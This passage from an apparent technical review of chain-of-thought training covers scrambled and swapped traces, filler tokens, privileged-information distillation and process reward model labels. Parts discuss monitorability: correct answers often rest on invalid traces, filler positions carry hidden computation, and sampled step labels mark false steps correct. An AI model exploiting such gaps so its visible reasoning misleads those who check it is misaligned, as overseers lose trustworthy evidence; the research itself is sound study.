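Puduppully and colleagues tested swapped traces on artificial school math problems. Each problem states several quantities in random order, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh, and asks for one that depends on some of the others. The trace computes one quantity per sentence. Arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 equals 16. The student models had 124 million parameters and were trained from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations.

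The researchers also scrambled traces from the front. They took the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the sentences and shuffled all the tokens in that opening together, leaving the later sentences intact. Because they always scrambled whole sentences, the 10% setting affected 21% of the tokens on average. The table shows answer accuracy.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
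|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 75% scrambled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100% scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None (answers only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

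Multiplication by 0 makes many answers 0, so a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. Against that baseline, the students trained on swapped traces or answers alone had almost no skill at 20 operations or more. Their scores in the first column are much higher because it includes many short problems, and both students solved nearly every problem with up to four operations. The gap between them was widest in the middle of the range. At ten operations, the student trained on answers alone scored 58.2% and the one trained on swapped traces scored 36.6%.

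The student seems to have learned to produce these swapped traces by rote. In two published examples, one about fish bones and the other about lizards, it wrote almost the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, with every quantity equal to zero, and then answered correctly. Choosing swapped traces with the same number of operations as the original problem made no difference to accuracy, which was 81.4% across the training range.

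Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did no measurable harm. The first sentence of a correct trace can't depend on any earlier result, so it usually restates a number from the problem, which the student can get from the problem itself. When the first 30% were scrambled, the student lost accuracy but still did far better than without a trace. A scrambled opening can still hold real intermediate results. In one example, the student wrote a jumble of tokens, then took two values from it, 13 and 22, and used them correctly in the readable part. In another, it took the wrong value, 5 instead of 19, and got the wrong answer as a result.

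Students trained on traces with 75% or more of the sentences scrambled did worse than students trained with no trace. On the longest problems, they mostly failed to finish writing, so their near-zero scores partly reflect jumbled output that never ended. A fully scrambled trace contains the right numbers and is as long as a correct one, but neither made up for the loss of order.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

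Even training on correct traces doesn't ensure that a student will write valid ones. Puduppully and colleagues trained a student only on correct traces, yet 7.5% of its right answers had an invalid trace at 20 operations and 31.6% did at 23. Doubling the training barely changed these rates. The maze students' correct paths also came with valid traces less often on longer mazes. For one student, the share with valid traces fell from 87.9% on Wilson mazes as long as those in training to 51.8% on the longest, while accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

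In the mathematics task, it is unusually easy to reach the right answer despite a bad step. Of the 750 invalid traces that ended in right answers at 23 operations, 352 did not parse. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but got the right value, because the two quantities happened to be equal or led to the same result. In 119 more, the student later multiplied a wrong value by zero, so the error did not affect the answer. Ordinary mathematics has fewer such coincidences, so 31.6% is not a general estimate.

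Valid traces were still much more likely to reach the right answer. On problems with 23 operations, 94% of them did, compared with 32% of invalid traces. But people who monitor models by reading their steps usually see the answer first, and a right answer became weaker evidence of valid steps as problems grew longer.

The students also learned to include unneeded steps. When the training traces computed every quantity in a problem, needed or not, the student included an average of 2.45 of the 2.66 unneeded quantities available in 15-operation problems. The student trained on minimal traces included almost none, partly because the answer to every training problem was the last quantity in the chain, so a student could leave out irrelevant steps just by computing toward the end. When the researchers asked for a different quantity in 20-operation problems, the share of correct solutions with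 unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Nearly all of the extra steps led toward the quantity in the original question.

Padding did not clearly hurt accuracy. Two students trained on padded traces scored 68.7% and 67.0% at 23 operations, above all three students trained on minimal traces (47.3% to 58.5%), though they did worse at 15 operations. Padded traces are longer, so the higher scores at 23 operations may reflect more practice with long solutions.

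### More room to compute

Irrelevant steps could still help by giving the model more computation before it answers. In a transformer, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and at each layer it can use results from earlier tokens. Ten extra tokens before the answer therefore give the model ten more places at every layer to hold intermediate results. Adding filler tokens such as dots doesn't add layers, so in a 30-layer model, information from the question still passes through at most 30 layers before the answer.

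Writing out steps removes this limit. The model feeds each new token back into its first layer, so ten written tokens allow a chain of more than 300 layers. The chain works only if the tokens carry results from one pass to the next. Dots can't carry results because they are always the same, and steps for a different problem can't either.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, tested extra tokens with no content. They added a pause token to the vocabulary and inserted copies of it into the training text, without training the model to predict them. In later tasks they placed 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. A 1-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks when both pretraining and fine-tuning included pauses. The gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where a model finds answers in a passage, but only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%.

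In control runs, adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Pretraining with pauses and then removing them brought clear gains on only two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from using pauses when answering, as the added-computation explanation predicts, and less from any lasting effect of pretraining with them.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for tasks where dots would help most. One task gives the model a list of digit pairs and asks whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in both positions. For example, (1, 2), (3, 4) and (6, 4) do, because both sums are 10. Each dot can hold the sum of two digit pairs, and the next layer can check all these sums against the list at once. A small transformer reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them it failed on the harder versions, even with five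 times as many training steps.

The model learned to use the dots only when Pfau and colleagues mixed in written solutions that broke the task into the same independent sums. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most reasoning traces, did not teach it to use the dots.

Dots also have theoretical limits. If the number of dots grows no faster than a power of the problem's length, the model can solve only problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can handle. Written steps can let it solve problems beyond that limit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives an example for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads from a single position. To decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, this model needs a written trace about as long as the string. With dots alone, the number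 of dots it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length.

### Filler in large models

Early commercial models did not benefit from dots, but some recent models do. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models that had to answer without written reasoning. Adding filler such as dots or counting raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. Filler before the question did not help. On a simpler task, in which the models added a number to a remembered fact, scrambled counting or alphabet sequences helped less than orderly ones.

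Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate results from the models' internal states at the filler positions. When they copied these states from one equation problem into another, DeepSeek V3 changed its answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases it gave the other problem's answer. So the filler positions held information that the model used. The intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers as when the model answered without filler. This fits the theory that filler spreads a single pass over more positions without adding sequential steps.

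Other models benefit less from filler, and some of the benefit doesn't come from extra computation on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B showed no significant gain. Qwen3-235B could improve at multiplication with other kinds of filler, but in one setting the gain remained even when the researchers stopped the filler positions from reading the question, so computation on the question at those positions can't explain it. Neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning with filler gave Qwen3-235B a lasting advantage from it.

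Extra tokens matter less when a model is already writing out its reasoning. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared pairs of solutions that a model had written to the same question using the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on competition mathematics. For five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, they were 1.9 points more accurate, and the successful ones tended to use the extra length for checking. Wang and Reid also gave models worked solutions with every number hidden. Wordier solutions helped more than concise ones in this test, but filler of the same length gave none of that benefit.

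### Why the two results differ

Compared with training on answers alone, training on swapped traces raised accuracy by 73 points on Wilson mazes and lowered it by 6 points in school mathematics. The quality of the baseline is the best available clue to why these results differ. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, fine-tuning it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in ordinary English. Before fine-tuning, it solved 1.3% of the Wilson test mazes.

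| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize that swapped traces still brought a large gain over the untrained model. But training on answers alone brought a slightly larger gain on Wilson mazes and did better than swapped traces on four of the five maze types. With this stronger baseline, the maze results resemble those from school mathematics. The 73-point gain therefore reflects how poorly the small student learned from answers alone as much as it reflects the value of swapped traces. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may also have seen mazes in pretraining and needed only to learn the answer format.

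The amount of training data may have contributed. Each student in the mathematics study saw about 51 million newly generated problems, whereas the small maze students made about four passes over the same 500,000 mazes. Models easily overfit repeated examples with short answers, and a long search trace might reduce overfitting even if it belongs to another maze. It would also give the student practice with coordinates and neighboring cells. This explanation is conjecture, because no experiment has varied the amount of data while comparing swapped traces with answers alone.

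Puduppully and colleagues suggest another reason why their student trained on swapped traces failed on longer problems while the maze students sometimes did well on new types of maze. It may be that harder arithmetic problems need more steps in sequence, while unfamiliar mazes only change the layout of the same grid. This doesn't explain why training on swapped traces was worse than training on no traces even within the training range.

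It is also not obvious that mazes need less sequential work. Pfau and colleagues expect that filler tokens alone will not let models decide whether two points in a network are connected. But that limit concerns networks of growing size, and these grids have only 900 cells. A model could first find pairs of cells two moves apart, then four, then eight, and ten rounds of doubling would cover any path. Extra tokens would give it more room to store the pairs. No one has checked whether the maze students do anything like this. It is hard to teach models to use filler tokens, so the students are less likely to have learned this on their own from swapped traces.

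Consistency alone can't explain the difference. Every example in the swapped mathematics training set had an irrelevant trace in the standard format, as in the fully swapped maze set, but mathematics accuracy fell below the baseline. Consistent traces may be easier to ignore, which would explain the U-shaped curve but not an advantage over training without traces.

For the small maze students, the remaining explanations are added computation, regularization and general knowledge of mazes. Neither research group had a student trained on swapped traces answer without writing a trace, or placed the irrelevant steps after the answer, where they could not add computation to it.

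## Gains from regularization and longer training

Swapped traces raised accuracy in the small maze students without giving them any information about the individual maze. Such step targets may help by keeping a student from memorizing the training answers. They may also just make it learn faster, in which case a student trained on answers alone would catch up if trained longer.

### A second target in the loss

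Training on steps and answers together minimizes a joint loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + w\,L_{\text{steps}}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the steps count in the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on traces sums the loss over all tokens, so $w$ is 1.

The extra loss term on the trace gives the student more to learn from each example. Suppose the student already assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9. The answer then adds only 0.11 to the loss, so training on answers alone hardly changes the student on that problem. If the trace has 36 tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.5, they add about 25 to the loss, and training on them keeps changing the parameters. This can speed up training if some of those changes also help with the answer.

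The student also predicts steps and answers from the same internal features. Memorizing which answer goes with which problem could lower the answer loss but wouldn't help predict the steps, so the joint loss favors features that help with both. Penaloza and colleagues rely on this sharing when one model acts as both teacher and student, because what the model learns about using $x^*$ can carry over to attempts without $x^*$.

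Martínez-García, Vadillo and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged learning via a multi-task distilled approach*, trained networks to predict the privileged features from the ordinary ones and then the label from both. They report better results than earlier methods on tables of data and on images. In their joint loss, privileged feature $j$ contributes

$$\frac{\ell_j}{2\theta_j^2} + \log\theta_j$$

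where $\ell_j$ is the error in predicting that feature and training adjusts $\theta_j$ along with the network. The expression is smallest when $\theta_j^2 = \ell_j$, so a feature with an error of 4 gets a weight of 1/8 and one with an error of 0.25 gets a weight of 2. A feature that the network can't predict loses most of its influence. Fine-tuning on traces has no such safeguard, because it gives a random step the same weight as a sensible one.

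Errors in the steps may even do some good by making the targets less certain. Label smoothing, a common form of regularization, does this on purpose. It replaces a label $q$, which gives the right class a probability of 1, with

$$q'(k) = (1-\alpha)\,q(k) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. For the ten digits and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the right digit and 0.01 for each of the others. A training set in which a tenth of the digits are random has the same targets on average, and so discourages overconfidence in a similar way. But a noisy trace repeats the same particular error every time the student sees it, so a large student may eventually memorize the error.

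### Learning from a bad teacher

Soft labels from a teacher can also regularize a student. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) tested this with image classifiers. One teacher, trained for a single pass through the data, classified only 15.5% of images correctly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The table shows how many percentage points two small students gained from different soft labels.

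| Source of the soft labels | MobileNetV2 (68.4% alone) | ShuffleNetV2 (70.3% alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained teacher | +2.67 | +1.71 |
| Teacher with 15.5% accuracy | +2.27 | +1.48 |
| Earlier copy of the student | +2.58 | +1.89 |
| Hand-made teacher | +2.50 | +1.75 |
| Label smoothing | +0.94 | +0.49 |

The bad teacher produced about 85% of the good teacher's gain. Yuan and colleagues explain this by comparing the two losses. At a temperature of 1, distillation uses the target

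$$\tilde q(k) = (1-\alpha)\,q(k) + \alpha\,p^{\text{teacher}}(k)$$

which is label smoothing with the teacher's probabilities in place of $1/K$. They conclude that regularization matters at least as much in distillation as what the teacher knows about similarities between classes.

A teacher with 15.5% accuracy still carries some information, though. It is fifteen times as accurate as guessing, and even when it mistakes an oak for a maple, its output reflects that the two look alike. The hand-made teacher is a better control because it contains no information beyond the true label. It gives the right class a probability of at least 0.9, divides the rest equally among the other classes, and softens the result with a high temperature, yet it matched the fully trained teacher. Plain label smoothing achieved only about a third of the gain, so the amount and kind of smoothing evidently matter.

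Other results suggest that the teacher's knowledge matters too. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), distilled students beat students trained with label smoothing. Training the teacher with label smoothing made the teacher more accurate but its students worse, which is hard to explain if any soft targets would do. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes that smoothing harms the students, but concludes that the teacher's accuracy affects a given student most. Even in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a teacher with 9.4% accuracy on a harder set of images raised ShuffleNetV2's accuracy by only 0.15 points, while a fully trained teacher raised it by 0.68.

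### Random features, zeros and longer training

Research on privileged information has used stricter controls. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla gave SVM+ randomly generated privileged features $x^*$ in *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+* (2014). *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the results were identical to those of an ordinary support vector machine. The random features therefore did no harm but had no regularizing benefit. That result alone doesn't show whether real privileged features would have done better.

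Provodin and colleagues reran the experiments that introduced generalized distillation. In one simulation, each example had 50 ordinary features, and $x^*$ was its exact distance from the true boundary between the classes. With 200 training examples, the distilled student was right 95% of the time, and a student without $x^*$ was right 87% of the time. The student without $x^*$ improved to 92% with 500 examples, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000, while the distilled student stayed at 95%.

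The lead at 200 examples probably reflects information and not just regularization, since the distances nearly determine the boundary. With enough labels, the ordinary student can learn the same boundary without the distances. Provodin and colleagues object that real teachers rarely have such perfect information, which limits the practical value of the result.

The other gains they examined had simpler causes. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the teacher saw full images and the student saw them at a quarter of the width and height. The student beat a model without $x^*$ after 50 passes through the data, but the lead disappeared when all the models trained for longer. The student also depended on a teacher that had already made 50 passes, so distillation hadn't saved any computation.

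In an experiment on a robot arm, the code mistakenly divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, so raising the temperature moved the student's targets toward zero. When Provodin and colleagues set the targets to exactly zero, they matched the best student's performance. The student had improved because its predictions were pulled toward zero, a form of regularization, and not because of anything it learned from the teacher.

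They also tested TRAM, a method from *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) for training on unreliable labels. TRAM gives a network two output branches, or heads. One head sees $x^*$, which might be the labeler's identity, and its errors train the features that both heads share. The other head learns to make the final predictions from those features without $x^*$. In a small regression task with 30% random labels, TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network. Replacing every $x^*$ with zeros made no difference, so the benefit came from the network's design. With enough training, the ordinary network did equally well.

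Provodin and colleagues then compared the methods on four real datasets. In the table, the teacher still has access to $x^*$ at test time. The first two rows use a ranking score from 0 (guessing) to 100, and the others use accuracy.

| Task | No $x^*$ | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
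| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teachers' scores show that $x^*$ was informative, but the students gained nothing from it. The datasets are also large. The three whose sizes Provodin and colleagues report have about 90,000 to 900,000 records each. An ordinary network had plenty of labels to learn from and was unlikely to overfit, so neither extra information nor regularization could help much.

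*PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher can teach a student nothing. In its example, a student writes ten random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same, which happens once in 512 attempts. The teacher can see the student's finished attempt, so it always succeeds by repeating the last bit in every position. But the student can't know the last bit in advance. From its point of view, the teacher chooses 0 and 1 equally often, as the student already does, so imitating the teacher changes nothing. Something similar may have happened with repeat purchases. A click is a strong sign that a shopper will buy, but a model that can't see clicks can benefit from that signal only if it can predict them.

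### When the content of privileged information matters

Other experiments show that the choice of $x^*$ can make a large difference. Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, trained image classifiers on labels from unreliable annotators. On one set of photos, where only 35% of the labels were right and $x^*$ held detailed information about how each label was made, TRAM raised accuracy from 55.0% to 64.9%. On another, where $x^*$ contained only averages over batches of photos, TRAM scored 80.5% and an ordinary network 80.6%.

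On the second set, they replaced the averages with a signal showing which labels were wrong, and TRAM's accuracy rose to 87.9%. The photos and the network were the same, so the network's design can't explain this gain. Provodin and colleagues' results with zeros come from their regression task, so they don't show that $x^*$ is always irrelevant.

Giving the network the training label as $x^*$ cut TRAM's accuracy on the second set to only 48.9%. The network could read the label from $x^*$, so it learned little from the photos. Reasoning traces that reveal the answer carry a similar risk.

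Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found that random vectors can help if each training example has its own. The network can use the vector to memorize a wrong label, which keeps the error from distorting the features it learns from the photos. This privileged information regularizes training even though it contains no information about the task. Zeros can't have this effect because they are the same for every example.

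Recent work on language models often includes a baseline without privileged information. *DOPD* (2026) compared several forms of $x^*$ in distillation where the student learns from its own attempts. Short hints for each step, without the detailed working, brought the largest gains, at 8.3 and 10.4 points. Supplying the final answer instead produced a worse student than supplying no privileged information. *VC-OPD* (2026) found that, on visual mathematics problems, the $x^*$ that gives the teacher its best score does not necessarily produce the best student.

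Privileged information can also harm models that already reason at length. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that it reduced their scores by up to 17% in relative terms, and argues that the risk grows the more $x^*$ presupposes the solution. If regularization explained everything, a hint and a final answer should have had much more similar effects.

### Putting the trace after the answer

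Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested these explanations on reasoning traces. They trained some students to write the trace before the answer, as usual, and others to write the answer first. For an answer-first student, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(a \mid x) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, a)$$

The answer term is the same as in outcome supervision. At inference, the student can stop as soon as it has answered, so the trace can't give it extra computation or a result to copy. This makes answer-first training the cleanest case of privileged information in language models, because the trace can affect the answer only by changing the parameters during training.

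The teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which received the correct answer and wrote a trace to support it. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, and the tests were three sets of multiple-choice questions on common sense and elementary science. The table gives the average accuracy of the three students.

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
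| Trace, then answer | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Answer, then trace | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Scrambled trace, then answer | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then scrambled trace | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| Answer, then scrambled key tokens | 72.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| Answer, then words chosen by people | – | – | 73.4% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |

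Every student did better on every test when the trace came after the answer than when it came before. Averaged over all nine comparisons, the trace added 8.3 points when it came after the answer and 5.0 when it came before. Undertraining probably does not explain the gain over answer-only training, because Wadhwa and colleagues trained each student until its performance stopped improving.

Scrambled traces kept about 86% of the gain when placed after the answer, but placing them before it reduced accuracy on QuaRel to 32.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between its two choices. Students trained with scrambled traces before the answer probably often failed to produce a usable one. When Wadhwa and colleagues masked most of the words in a trace placed before the answer, the students wrote long runs of the mask symbol and often reached the length limit.

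The key tokens show what the students were learning. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster. Its key tokens include "strength", "throw" and "faster", which connect the bodybuilder to the pitch whatever order they appear in. To predict "strength" from the question and the answer, the student has to represent the fact that bodybuilders are strong, and it can then use that representation to answer other questions.

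Wadhwa and colleagues chose these tokens by measuring how much each one affected a trained GPT-2 model's answer. They kept 15 tokens from traces that averaged 36. When people chose the important words instead, the gain on QuaRel was about half as large. Fifteen words similar to the answer produced virtually no gain, even though they also gave the student something extra to predict.

The masking results support the same conclusion. Traces placed after the answer helped until more than about 60% of their tokens were masked. Beyond that, students did no better than with answers alone. An extra target was therefore not enough; the benefit depended on which words it contained. The key tokens help by shaping shared features, as a regularizer might, but they also give the student information about the task.

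These controls don't rule out some regularization. Mask symbols and words similar to the answer are easy to predict once the student has learned the pattern, so they soon stop affecting training. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test placing a trace from another question after the answer. Such a trace would stay hard to predict but contain no information about the current question.

They tested added computation separately by putting a fixed number of meaningless tokens before GPT-2's answer. Accuracy rose up to about 11 tokens, later declined, and never reached the accuracy achieved by training on traces. So extra computation may have contributed a little to the results for traces placed before the answer, but not to those for traces placed after it.

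The advantage of answering first probably depends on the task. A model can often choose between a nerd and a bodybuilder in a single pass, but a long chain of calculations is harder to complete without written steps.

### Controls for experiments on traces

Each control below removes one possible source of a gain over training on answers alone.

| Control | If the gain disappears | If the gain remains |
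|---|---|---|
| Train the answer-only student until it stops improving | The steps only made training faster | The steps changed what the student finally learned |
| Replace the steps with a constant | The gain depended on what the steps contained | The network's design or added computation is enough |
| Scramble the tokens within each trace | The gain depended on their order | The words alone, or regularization, are enough |
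| Use steps from another problem | The gain depended on information about each problem | Form, general knowledge of the domain, added computation or regularization remains |
| Put the steps after the answer | The student needed to write the steps before answering | Added computation is not the cause |
| Use many more training problems | Answers eventually teach the same thing, or overfitting was the problem | The steps supply something that answers teach slowly or not at all |

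Matching the training length is especially useful for distinguishing faster learning from regularization. If steps only speed up learning, the answer-only student will catch up. If they prevent overfitting, more passes over the same data may widen the gap. Increasing the sample size is a weaker test, because gains from both regularization and information can shrink as data accumulate. In the simulation with distances from the boundary, $x^*$ was informative, but its benefit disappeared at 2,000 examples.

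The main experiments on flawed traces use only some of these controls. Yu and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues compared students trained on wrong-answer traces with untrained students, not with students trained on answers alone. Gandhi and colleagues did include a constant control, which used placeholder tokens.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained students on answers alone, but they did not train on a larger set of mazes or place the traces after the answer, so regularization remains a plausible cause of their gain from swapped traces. Moving the swapped traces after the answer would help test this, because any remaining gain would have to come from regularization or general knowledge of the domain.

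## When the grades on the steps are wrong

A wrong grade changes which steps a developer selects or rewards but, unlike swapping or scrambling a trace, leaves the text of the steps unchanged. The harm depends on the kind of mistake the grader makes, and some kinds are very common with the cheapest way of labeling steps.

### Where step labels come from

A process reward model reads a problem and the steps so far and gives a probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. Developers often build one from a language model by replacing its next-token output with a single score. They then train it on labeled steps by minimizing

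$$-\sum_t \big[\hat y_t \log p_t + (1-\hat y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The model learns to reproduce the labels, including any consistent mistakes in them.

The labels may come from people. For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Before the main phase, each labeler had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Even experts find it difficult to grade solutions to hard problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 3,400 solutions in which a grader must find the first error or conclude that there is none. Its annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could consult a reference solution, but the team still discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because too few annotators agreed.

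A cheaper option is to prompt a general language model to judge each step. Cheaper still, in human effort, is the sampling method that Xiao and Zhu describe, in which a model completes the solution several times from each step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write the resulting grade for step $t$ as

$$c_t = \frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all completions from step } t}$$

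Some developers train the grader on $c_t$ itself, which they call a soft label, as in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024). Others use an any-success label, which marks the step correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. If 3 of 8 completions from a wrong step reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the any-success label is "correct".

Sampling at every step is slow, since a 16-step solution with 8 completions per step takes 128 in total. Luo and colleagues reduce this by starting in the middle. If any completion from there succeeds, they look for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. Repeating this finds the error in about 4 rounds, or 32 completions. The shortcut assumes that no completion succeeds after an error, so if the model recovers from a mistake, the search moves on to later steps and misses it.

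### What a sampled label measures

A sampled label measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. In the pens example, a model that continues from "3 × 4 = 11" may recompute the product as 12 and reach the right answer, 7. If it does so 37.5% of the time, at least one of 8 completions succeeds with probability $1 - 0.625^8$, or 98%, so the any-success label will almost always mark this false step as correct.

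On hard problems, valid steps can also get the label "wrong". Suppose the model finishes the solution correctly only 10% of the time after a valid step. The chance that all 8 completions fail is then $0.9^8$, or 43%, and if they do, the step is labeled "wrong". With 64 completions this would almost never happen, but a false step with a 10% chance of recovery would almost always get the label "correct". More sampling gives a better estimate of the chance of success, but that chance can be the same for a false step in an easy problem and a valid step in a hard one. The estimate also depends on the model that writes the completions, so switching to a stronger model can change a step's label.

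### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome supervision, they had the model write solutions, trained it on those with correct answers, and repeated this. For process supervision, they fine-tuned it on human-written solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems the model got wrong and the percentage of correct answers with a major mistake in the steps. Each final answer came from 96 attempts, either by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

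| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar answer accuracy but different rates of reasoning error. The reasoning error rates are imprecise because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

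The outcome reward model did surprisingly well at reducing flawed steps. Uesato and colleagues had trained it by giving every step in a solution the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. This is equivalent to the sampling formula with a single completion. Yet the model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, and with outcome-based labels like those it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model finds it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the final answer. They warn that the result may depend on the subject, since false steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers, though this is broadly true only of easier problems like those in GSM8K.

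Lightman and colleagues switched to the MATH dataset and used GPT-4 to write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. A process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority vote. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

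The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on identical solutions. Their large process reward model replaced human labelers, grading every step for one set of small reward models and only whole solutions for another. A third set was trained on automatic checks of the final answer. Step grades gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution grades from the large model beat answer checking, probably because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The researchers tested only how well the reward models chose among finished solutions and did no reinforcement learning.

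Newer models have made these accuracy scores obsolete. By early 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 96.7% on GSM8K and 87.1% on MATH by majority vote over eight attempts. The finding about reasoning errors has held up better. Later work has moved from grade-school problems to harder ones, where sampled labels do much worse.

### Sampled labels on harder problems

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained graders from the same starting model on labels from different sources. They tested each grader in two ways. In the selection test, the grader chose among eight solutions to each problem, and its score is the average accuracy on seven benchmarks. On ProcessBench, it had to locate the first error, if any, in each solution. That score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed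 solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which is low if either accuracy is low.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Selection | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, public dataset | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampling, new dataset | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, same new dataset | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

On the new dataset, sampled labels gave the best result for choosing answers but did much worse than human labels at finding errors. None of the four graders beat majority vote, which scored 66.2.

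The grader trained on the new sampled labels lost more accuracy on harder problems than the one trained on human labels, which is consistent with the arithmetic of sampling. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the two scored 74.0 and 68.2 respectively. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, they scored 19.8 and 44.3. The sampling-based grader found the first error in only 12.1% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and wrongly reported errors in nearly half of the sound ones. The judge-based grader found the first error in 22.3% of the flawed solutions and accepted 95.4% of the sound ones.

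Human labels may have an extra advantage on ProcessBench, because people also marked the first errors there and may apply similar standards. The comparison between sampling labels and the judge's labels is cleaner because both were applied to the same solutions, and the judge's labels produced a model that was better at finding errors.

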